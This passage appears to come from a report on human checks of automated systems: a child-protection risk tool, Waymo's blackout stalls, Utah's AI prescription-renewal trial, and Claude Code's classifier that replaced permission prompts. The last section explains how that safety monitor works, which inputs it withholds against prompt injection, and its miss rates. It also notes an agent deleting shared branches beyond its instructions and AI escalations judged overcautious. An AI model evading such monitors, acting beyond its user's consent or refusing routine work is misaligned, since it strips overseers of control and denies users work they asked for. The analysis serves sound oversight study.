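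Evidence from Allegheny County itself also counts against unaided judgement. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) analysed nearly 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the county introduced the tool, reports about Black children were roughly 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

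After the tool was introduced, the overall racial gap in investigations shrank by 3.3 points from about 11 points. The gap in removals from home within three months shrank by about half. Judged by later removals, staff missed fewer children in danger and investigated fewer families needlessly, among both Black and white children. The drop in missed cases came from reports with the highest scores, where the default is to investigate, so making those reports harder to turn down probably helped.

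Two of the study's three authors helped build the tool. The study compares time periods, so it can't show which individual overrides were mistakes. Its results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, since staff with the tool may do better than both staff without it and the tool alone. A field experiment elsewhere, *Better Together?* (2025), also found that giving workers a score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

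A worker's stated reason for an override is weak evidence that the override was right. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and noticed extreme ones, but seldom changed a decision to fit the score. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked context. That criticism was correct in the case of the jailed father in Allegheny County, but a caseworker can make it about any family.

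According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, call workers in Allegheny County didn't learn what happened to the families afterwards, so they had little chance to find out which of their judgements were wrong. The county could test the workers on old calls with known outcomes, altering some of the scores, without putting any child at risk.

### The tool in 2026

The county appears to still use the tool. Its Department of Human Services describes it in the present tense on an undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. A second version, introduced in November 2018, stopped counting a family's use of public assistance and began using birth records. That year the county also added the type of allegation to the calculation because staff wanted the score to reflect it.

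The current version of the screening tool shows a notice without a number for the highest-risk families, and another for low-risk families with no young children. The low-risk notice recommends against an investigation, but a worker can recommend one without a supervisor's special approval. It is therefore easier to override the tool to investigate a family than to decline to investigate one.

Project Milk Carton's *The Number That Knocks* (2026), a newsletter article critical of such tools, says that a federal inquiry into whether the Allegheny tool discriminates against people with disabilities has been open since 2022 and had published no findings by July. It also reports that the federal government has offered state, territorial and tribal agencies $6 million to try predictive tools in child welfare, including at hotlines.

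## Waymo's stalled robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

The software in a driverless Waymo robotaxi can stop the car and request help from a person when the next move is unclear. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and so many cars requested help that the people responding fell behind. Robotaxis stood in junctions with their hazard lights blinking, and one held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

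### A car that asks before it goes

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has "remote assistance agents" who answer questions from its cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the agents don't watch the cars continuously or drive them. They give advice, which the car's software either uses or rejects. In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Only a US team that deals with crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

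When a traffic light is dark, Waymo's software treats the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes sends a request to an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The car waits for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) says that it designed the cars to wait so that they wouldn't enter a junction when they shouldn't, and that agents usually answer promptly.

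The default is therefore the cautious one, as it was for Citigroup's suspended share orders, but a waiting car can block a street.

### The afternoon of 20 December

The outage began at 13:09 and peaked about two hours later, when some 130,000 customers had no power, according to figures from the utility PG&E reported in Smart Cities Dive (2025). The cars handled the conditions for several hours. They crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later. At about 17:00, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed.

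*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes the effects. An ambulance set out at 17:14 and met a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called the company's hotline for emergency services at 17:28 and were still asking at 17:55 when a crew would come. At 17:43 a dispatcher called about another car blocking a street near a fire and was still on hold ten minutes later. Waymo suspended its service at about 17:55.

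Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, which the CPUC defines as a car standing for two minutes or more and unable to proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) both refer to 1,500 robotaxis, but that is roughly the number of stops. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two, but the city knows of at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car.

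The number of stops is a poor measure of how badly the cars blocked traffic. Some cars were queuing behind other vehicles, and even if every stop had been at a dark signal, at least 5,400 of the 7,000 crossings involved no long wait. The city recorded 42 incidents involving robotaxis, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo blocked public transport. These records probably understate the problem, because staff had more urgent things to do than write reports. The city doesn't know how long the cars blocked traffic. Waymo declined to say at a hearing in March, and it claims confidentiality for the detailed data it gives the CPUC.

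### Fifty requests a minute

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a checkpoint like this can fall behind. Suppose 20 agents each clear one request a minute, and ten requests a minute arrive on an ordinary day. If a blackout raises that to 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and the last car in the queue will wait 15 minutes for its answer.

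If *a* requests arrive each minute and the agents can clear *c*, the last car's wait after *t* minutes is

(*a* − *c*) × *t* / *c*.

There are too few agents in this example, even though they never make a mistake or lose concentration. Limits on a reviewer's attention are a separate problem.

The delay also outlasts the surge. If requests drop back to ten a minute, the agents reduce the backlog by only ten a minute, so they need half an hour to clear it. By then many of the requests are out of date, because a car that has waited 15 minutes for an answer on whether it can go may have to send a new request.

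In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suspects that the way companies sort and assign requests can make the jams worse. Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may tell a car to go before the car blocking it has moved.

Fifty agents could have kept up in the example, but on an ordinary day 40 of them would have nothing to do. Toyota needs only one team leader for about eight workers because faults on an assembly line mostly turn up at one station at a time. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at once. Even if all 70 of Waymo's agents had worked only on San Francisco, each would have had about 12 of the 829 cars. Myrna Melgar, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, told KQED that Waymo's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not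 for disasters.

The hotline for emergency services was meant to be a faster way to reach Waymo, but it was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA reports that Waymo blamed the slow answers on the same surge in requests. An escalation route needs its own spare capacity, or it fails just when people need it. The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called five times and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

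### Where a car can safely stop

Waiting at a dark junction is usually safer for the passengers than driving into it at the wrong moment, but it is more dangerous for a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind the car. A car that blocks a junction is therefore not in a safe state, even if nobody inside it is in danger.

SAE J3016, the industry standard that sorts automated driving into levels, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. At level 4, which Waymo claims, the system must reach this condition without human help. Smith has argued for four years that the term needs a minimum standard, so that not every kind of stop counts. Smith thinks a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, in a way a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in level 3, where a person has to be ready to take over.

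A deadline would make waiting safer. If no answer came within, say, a minute, the car could leave the junction and park in the first legal space, where it could wait an hour without blocking an ambulance. This wouldn't work in a street that was already jammed, and hundreds of cars looking for a space would add to the traffic.

### Halting the whole fleet

When Waymo suspended its service, it stopped taking new trips but still had hundreds of cars on the streets, whereas Knight Capital could have stopped its runaway trading at once by cutting its connection to the exchanges. Waymo had the cars pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. Some of its own buildings had lost power, and returning cars still had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out.

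The city received the most reports between 18:00 and 20:00, after the suspension. Some may have been late reports about cars that had been stuck for a while, but dispatchers kept calling the hotline until about 20:00. Mayor Daniel Lurie had been texting the locations of stalled cars to Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, since 17:46. At 20:24 she replied that all of them were clear, and apologised that her staff hadn't told him sooner, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

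It isn't clear who prompted the halt. Waymo attributes the decision to slow answers and congestion in its filing, but mentions the city's advice to stay off the streets in its blog post. Lurie told reporters he had called Mawakana to ask her to "get the cars off the road immediately".

Either way, nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. In the invented example, the agents are a minute behind after 40 seconds, with 20 cars waiting. An automatic rule could pause new trips into the area at that point. Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, but people still decide how to respond.

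### Fewer questions, fewer checks

Waymo can also now mark a district as blacked out so that cars there request fewer confirmations. It introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small, and says it is now adapting them to the fleet's current size.

When cars send agents fewer requests, fewer cars stall, but the agents also have fewer chances to catch a mistake. How much this matters depends on how often agents told a car at a dark signal not to go, a figure Waymo's accounts of the blackout don't include.

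A threshold like the one in the first section suggests that the cars should send fewer requests when the queue is long. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a collision is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary wait of a few seconds, and that an agent would always prevent it. A car that sends a request has to wait whether or not there is any danger, so the request is worthwhile whenever the chance of a collision is above 0.1%. If a long queue and a blocked street make the wait 100 times as bad, the threshold rises to 10%. But a blackout also makes collisions more likely, since streets are dark and other drivers are confused, so the risk will sometimes exceed even the higher threshold.

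Marking a whole district makes sense because one person can establish that the signals are out there, so 800 cars don't each need to request confirmation. If that person marks the wrong district, though, every car in it gets the same wrong information. Even with correct information about the blackout, a car still has to predict whether the van on its left will give way.

Human advice can be wrong as well. Robotaxi companies say their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office reports that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this.

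William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been allowed to proceed without the human check. Waymo's safety record partly supports his view. By the company's count, its cars have 88% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. But Waymo achieved that record with the checks in place, so it can't show how safe the cars would be without them.

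### An earthquake instead of a blackout

Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thinks regulators should require robotaxi companies to prove they can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and ensure that companies have a backup for them. Both favor extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size.

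An earthquake could also bring down the mobile phone network. Smith notes that without wireless communications the cars would get no remote help. Adding more agents would then make no difference, and the outcome would depend on what a car does when it can't reach one.

In January Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address in its current review of robotaxi rules. At the city's hearing on 2 March, Waymo's incident response manager, Sam Cooper, took "full responsibility for the communication gaps", but he couldn't say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges and wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into the cars' software.

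The state holds most of the power to regulate Waymo. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April, which it summarises in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and, when an official closes off an emergency zone, direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The rules also require companies to report immobilised cars, and allow the DMV to limit a company's fleet size or where its cars drive.

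The 30-second limit applies to a firefighter's call, not a car's request. The DMV's summary mentions training and qualifications for remote assistants, but no minimum number of assistants and no limit on how long a car may wait for an answer. A state bill, SB 1246, would require companies to move a blocking car within 5 minutes of detecting the obstruction, or within 30 minutes if it needed a tow, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

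The CPUC has so far concentrated on other matters. An August letter (CPUC, 2026) deals with Waymo's request for approval of an updated passenger safety plan, which it needed because the DMV had let it drive in more of the state. A proposed ruling in September, the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), deals with exemptions, permits and airports.

Waymo cars clogged San Francisco's streets again after the fireworks on 4 July. Lurie wrote to the state that the manual overrides for emergency crews reportedly "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", but the rest of the service kept running. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the order followed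 encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

A day later, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco. Several robotaxis got stuck and caused traffic jams, and Waymo again paused its service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The alert that Waymo described in January counts requests about dark traffic signals, so it wouldn't have detected cars stuck at a flooded street.

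## Utah's trial of prescription renewals by AI

Waymo is cutting back its human checks now that its fleet has grown. Utah planned similar cuts in advance for a trial in which an AI system renews prescriptions. At first, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Later, the doctor reviews every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy, and eventually only a sample.

The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs an online AI health assistant and sells video visits with doctors. A patient whose blood pressure pills are running out can ask it for another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply, for a $4 fee, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The system is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

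Normally only a licensed person may renew a prescription, but a 2024 law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend some rules while a company tests an AI product. The trial began in January 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

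The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The system may renew only the 192 drugs on an approved list. The list works as a hard block, like those on hospital drug orders, but it blocks whole drugs instead of risky combinations.

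The list includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as vitamins. According to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it leaves out controlled substances (drugs that the law restricts because people misuse them), injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, such as warfarin.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. If the software can't read the details or match the name, it turns the patient away and gives them an email address for technical support, and no doctor sees the request. Otherwise, the software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a service that supplies records of what pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor.

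The AI then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and whether the treatment is working. It must escalate a case to a doctor if the answers conflict, the case is medically complicated or the guidelines don't cover it. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point.

If the AI recommends a renewal, a doctor reviews it before the pharmacy receives it, at least during the first phase. The prescription is labeled as coming from an AI system, and a pharmacist with doubts can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

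The state can halt the whole trial, because either the office or Doctronic may end the agreement "at any time, and for any reason". The company then loses its protection from the licensing rules.

The agreement calls for immediate attention to urgent cases but sets no deadline for a doctor to answer the rest, so a patient could run out of pills while waiting. As a partial remedy, a pharmacist in Utah may supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without a prescriber's approval. The refill can cover 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, but the patient has to know to ask for it.

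### Two hundred and fifty patients

| Phase | Patients | What a doctor reviews | If the doctor is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | The patient waits |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards | The patient may already be taking the drug |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | The patient may already be taking the drug |

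Sources disagree about what the first number, 250, counts. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Drug Topics (2026) refers to the first 250 requests. The correct unit is patients, because the signed agreement specifies "the first 250 patients".

The approved list divides the 192 drugs into nine classes, so requiring 250 reviews per class would mean 2,250 reviews before the doctor stepped back. With 250 patients in total, each drug averages about 1.3 patients if each patient renews one. Some patients renew two or three, but the common drugs will account for most requests, so some of the others will probably reach phase two without any reviews.

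Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires a review of every case. A review after the renewal can still prevent harm, because if a doctor finds a mistake the next morning, someone can phone the patient, who may have taken only one wrong pill.

Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase one can end, even if it has reached 250 patients, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The agreement lists what to measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds, so nobody outside the office can tell which results would keep the trial in phase one.

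### The first five months

The state published early results in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations justified and 31% overly cautious.

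For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows:

| | Doctor saw no need for more checks | Doctor wanted more checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalated | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

Doctors wanted more checks in 258 cases, and the AI escalated 193 of those, a catch rate of about 75%. Its false alarm rate, also judged by the doctors, was about 12%. The 91% figure is higher because most renewals are straightforward.

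The 87 needless escalations take up some of a doctor's time and delay the patient. In phase one the doctor catches the 65 missed cases, but in phase three most would go to the pharmacy without a doctor seeing them.

A missed case isn't necessarily dangerous, since the patient's test result might have been normal. Doctronic rated the risk in cases where its doctors and the AI disagreed, and the worst rating was "minor-to-moderate", according to the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The page, written about three months into the trial, also says that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

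The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Unless the AI also gets better at telling the cases apart, approving more requests would reduce the 87 but increase the 65.

### How 91% becomes 97%

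Some reports say that doctors found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. According to Fierce Healthcare, when the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually found the renewal appropriate. The 97% is the share of renewals that either doctor accepted.

This method can only raise the figure, because the second doctors didn't recheck the renewals that the first had approved. Of the 9% of renewals in dispute, they accepted about two-thirds, or 6% of the total. If they had also rechecked the other 91% and rejected the same number, both doctors would have approved only about 85% of all renewals.

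On the same assumption, the doctors would have agreed with each other in about 88% of cases. That is consistent with the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, which says that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The company's $4 fee pays for about a minute and a half of a doctor's time at $150 an hour, so Doctronic has a strong financial reason to want phase one to end. High agreement between its doctors and its software would help end it. There is no evidence that the doctors were lenient, but a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether its product still needs checking.

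Independent reviewers would face another problem, because the doctors based their decisions on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a patient's dizzy spells, or the patient didn't mention them, the doctor wouldn't know about them either. Call workers in Allegheny County could catch wrong scores because they had their own information. The state could measure the problem with a seeded test, in which actors would pose as patients with known reasons not to renew a drug. It would then count how many of these cases the AI caught and how many more the doctor caught.

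### What 250 reviews can establish

If phase one ends without a serious error, the true error rate could still be above zero. Write *p* for the chance of a serious error per patient. The chance of seeing none among *n* patients is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

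For 250 patients, the bound is 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, there would be about 12 serious errors among the next 1,000 patients, who would get their drugs before a doctor had reviewed the renewals. If phase two also had no serious errors, the bound would fall to 3/1,250, or 0.24%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients without a serious error.

Even the 1.2% bound holds only if the reviewing doctor notices every serious error. If the doctor notices only half, the bound doubles to 2.4%. It also holds only if later patients resemble the first 250, but people who try a new AI service early may be healthier or better at describing their symptoms.

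An average can also hide a dangerous group of drugs. If ten of the 250 patients take blood thinners and none comes to harm, the true error rate for patients on blood thinners could still be as high as 26%.

Phase three would be poor at finding rare errors. If the system made 10,000 renewals a month and ten contained a serious error, a 5% sample would miss all ten in about 60% of months, and a 10% sample would do so in about 35%. Sampling can show that a system has become much worse, but it leaves most individual mistakes for the patient or pharmacist to find.

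### The boards object

The state's Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, it asked for the trial's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep renewing without that decision may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

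The state refused the next day. The Department of Commerce replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that patients had to see a clinician at regular intervals, and that the office could change or cancel the trial. It also pointed out that the board's role is advisory.

The doctor's review is a good answer to the board's objection in phase one, but the objection applies mainly to the later phases. The department said that each later phase would depend on safe results in the previous one, and that the AI would still have to assess every patient fully and escalate difficult cases. It also said that doctors would at first review renewals soon after the AI issued them, and later review a random sample. Even so, most renewals would reach the pharmacy before a doctor had made the clinical decision that the board considers essential.

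In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, argues that the trial deserves serious analysis. She notes that many long-term prescriptions change little and that doctors who renew them by email do so unpaid, on top of a heavy workload. Careful individual review may therefore be the wrong standard for judging the AI. The office's memorandum says that in ordinary practice a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with limited attention to each. It adds that precise national figures on the depth of those reviews are scarce, so nobody can say whether the AI does better.

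Refusing or delaying renewals can also harm patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking medicines as prescribed. But people skip medicines for many reasons, and the office says it doesn't yet have robust evidence that the trial helps.

### The records that the AI may not have

Critics also objected that Doctronic doesn't need a patient's full medical record to renew a prescription. Surescripts data can show that a pharmacy dispensed a blood pressure drug in March, but not that the patient's kidneys have since begun to fail. The 6 May memorandum describes three options.

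- Under a hard requirement, the AI could renew a drug only if Doctronic obtained the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient agreed to a free video appointment.
- Under a soft requirement, Doctronic would recommend both and record the reason if the patient declined.
- The state could also leave the rules as they were.

The office chose the soft requirement. A hard one would shut out many of the people the trial is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. The office also argued that the approved list already left out the riskiest drugs, that pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions without full records, and that the trial would produce useful data.

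The memorandum acknowledges that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. Part of its case for the soft requirement also depends on the doctor's review in phase one, and that part will no longer apply when the phase ends.

The memorandum is stricter about drugs that members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had questioned. It proposes removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. For three blood thinners, the AI would ask about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned operations before each renewal, and send the case to a doctor if any answer is yes. Current laboratory results would also have to be on file, whereas the office had originally approved these drugs without making any part of the medical record mandatory.

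The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It wanted the waiver removed and the cap lifted for claims about renewals in the trial. The state's slides list changes to the terms to clarify liability.

### Still in phase one

A doctor still had to approve every renewal in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The agreement's original 12-month term ended that month. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, but the state doesn't appear to have announced one. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that the state had kept the programme and dropped two drugs from the list.

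The state has commissioned an independent evaluation, including a check of the data Doctronic reported, but no results seem to be public yet. An outside team had earlier tried to trick the system and found potential weaknesses. The office said that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard blocks prevented the AI from supplying controlled substances. In June, the American College of Physicians urged the medical board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals unless independently validated evidence shows that they are safe and effective.

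In October the state approved three more health trials. One, from August AI, also renews existing prescriptions and will move from review before renewal to review afterwards, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). HealthDay reports that August AI needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight.

Another company, Nolla Health, lets its AI write new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued, and the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after they are issued. From then on, a doctor checks at least 10% each month. If the first 100 patients' prescriptions contain no serious errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the rate of serious errors. This is a weaker bound than Doctronic's, though an acne cream can do much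 less harm than a blood thinner. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its trial, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

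## Permission prompts in Claude Code and the classifier that replaced them

Utah plans to reduce its doctors' reviews in stages as its AI builds a record. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has already made a similar change to Claude Code, its program for writing software. Claude Code used to ask the user for permission before running each command. A second AI model now answers most of those requests, and Anthropic has published a seeded test with more than a thousand people to justify the change.

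Claude Code is a coding agent. A user describes a task, such as fixing a fault in a website, and a language model works on it in a loop. It reads and edits files, runs commands, looks at the results and picks the next step. A command is a text instruction to the computer, and it can do something as minor as listing the contents of a folder or as serious as deleting a company's database.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default, under which the agent asked for approval before every command and file change. The user could approve, refuse, or approve and choose "don't ask again". If nobody answered, the agent waited. Waiting did no damage to the files, but the job could stall at an early step while the user was away.

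Other coding agents worked in much the same way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documents of 30 widely used AI agents. Agents that run commands asked before running them and before editing files, while browser agents tended to ask only before steps such as logins and payments. Four of the 30 worked autonomously with no documented way to stop them.

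### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering account *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

Like the low override rate in Poland's job centres, this doesn't prove that people are careless, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. For comparison, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude can write for their approval before a large task.

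The gap between 39% and 3% suggests that the same people read plans more closely than commands. It doesn't show how many dangerous commands they let through, because a user may reject a plan for being clumsy or missing the point, and few of those plans would have done any damage.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about these decisions. Their answers depended on how risky an action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. How closely they looked depended on their trust in the agent, the time they had and how much the task mattered. The researchers warn that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

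### Ways round the prompt

When a user clicks "don't ask again", Claude Code treats the approval as a settled preference. Many users went further and wrote rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule by June 2026, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

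Some of these rules were very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command, and that another 43% allow any program written in a language such as Python. The second kind is hardly narrower, since a Python program can delete files as easily as a command can. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect switched the prompts off. If they are percentages of those who had written a rule, about a quarter of all users had done so.

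Claude Code also has a mode that skips all the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in it. 62% of users had either tried that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. These users, like the Citigroup traders who raised their own order limits, could remove the stop meant to protect them and had an immediate reason to do so.

### From a command to a verdict

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier (here, a language model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) answers permission prompts in the user's place. The engineering account describes the process, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) gives the order in which the program applies the user's own rules.

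1. The user's rules come first. A rule that forbids an action beats any rule that allows it. Auto mode sets aside the broad permissions, such as the one for every Python program, because otherwise the classifier would never receive the most dangerous commands.
2. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do edits to files inside the project, because programmers keep a record of every version and can undo them.
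3. Everything else, including nearly all commands, goes to a fast filter. The model answers only yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the filter flags the action, the model examines the same material again and reasons about it before it decides.
5. A safe action runs. A block goes back to the agent with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, not a way round the block.
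6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. If the agent is running unattended, the program shuts it down.

Step 5 declines one action while the work continues, and step 6 halts the work. Both are cautious by default, because a blocked command runs only if someone or something later approves it.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, the results of earlier commands or the text of web pages. An explanation such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier" might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and an attacker can plant instructions in command results or web pages. Leaving these out makes the second check more independent of the first, because if the agent wrongly concludes that a folder is rubbish, the classifier doesn't see the reasoning behind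 that mistake.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the explanations and results made it perform worse on a set of real mistakes. With the commands alone, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier has more than twenty rules about what to block, and the main difficulty is deciding what the user agreed to. One user told the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on one laptop. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to somebody else. Auto mode should block both deletions, because anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

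By August, Anthropic had added "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or passwords to an outside address. These blocks bind only the agent, since the user can still leave auto mode or type the command personally. A company can make a prohibition binding on its employees too by putting it in central settings that they can't change.

### What the March figures mean for 10,000 actions

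Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 invented attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | Fast filter alone | Filter and slower judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

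Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the fast filter would block 850 and the full process 40. After a needless block, the agent usually needs only one more attempt, but the block also counts towards the limit of 20. A session of entirely harmless work would reach that limit after about 235 checked actions with the filter alone and about 5,000 with both stages, so the slower judgement allows a long session to run without a person.

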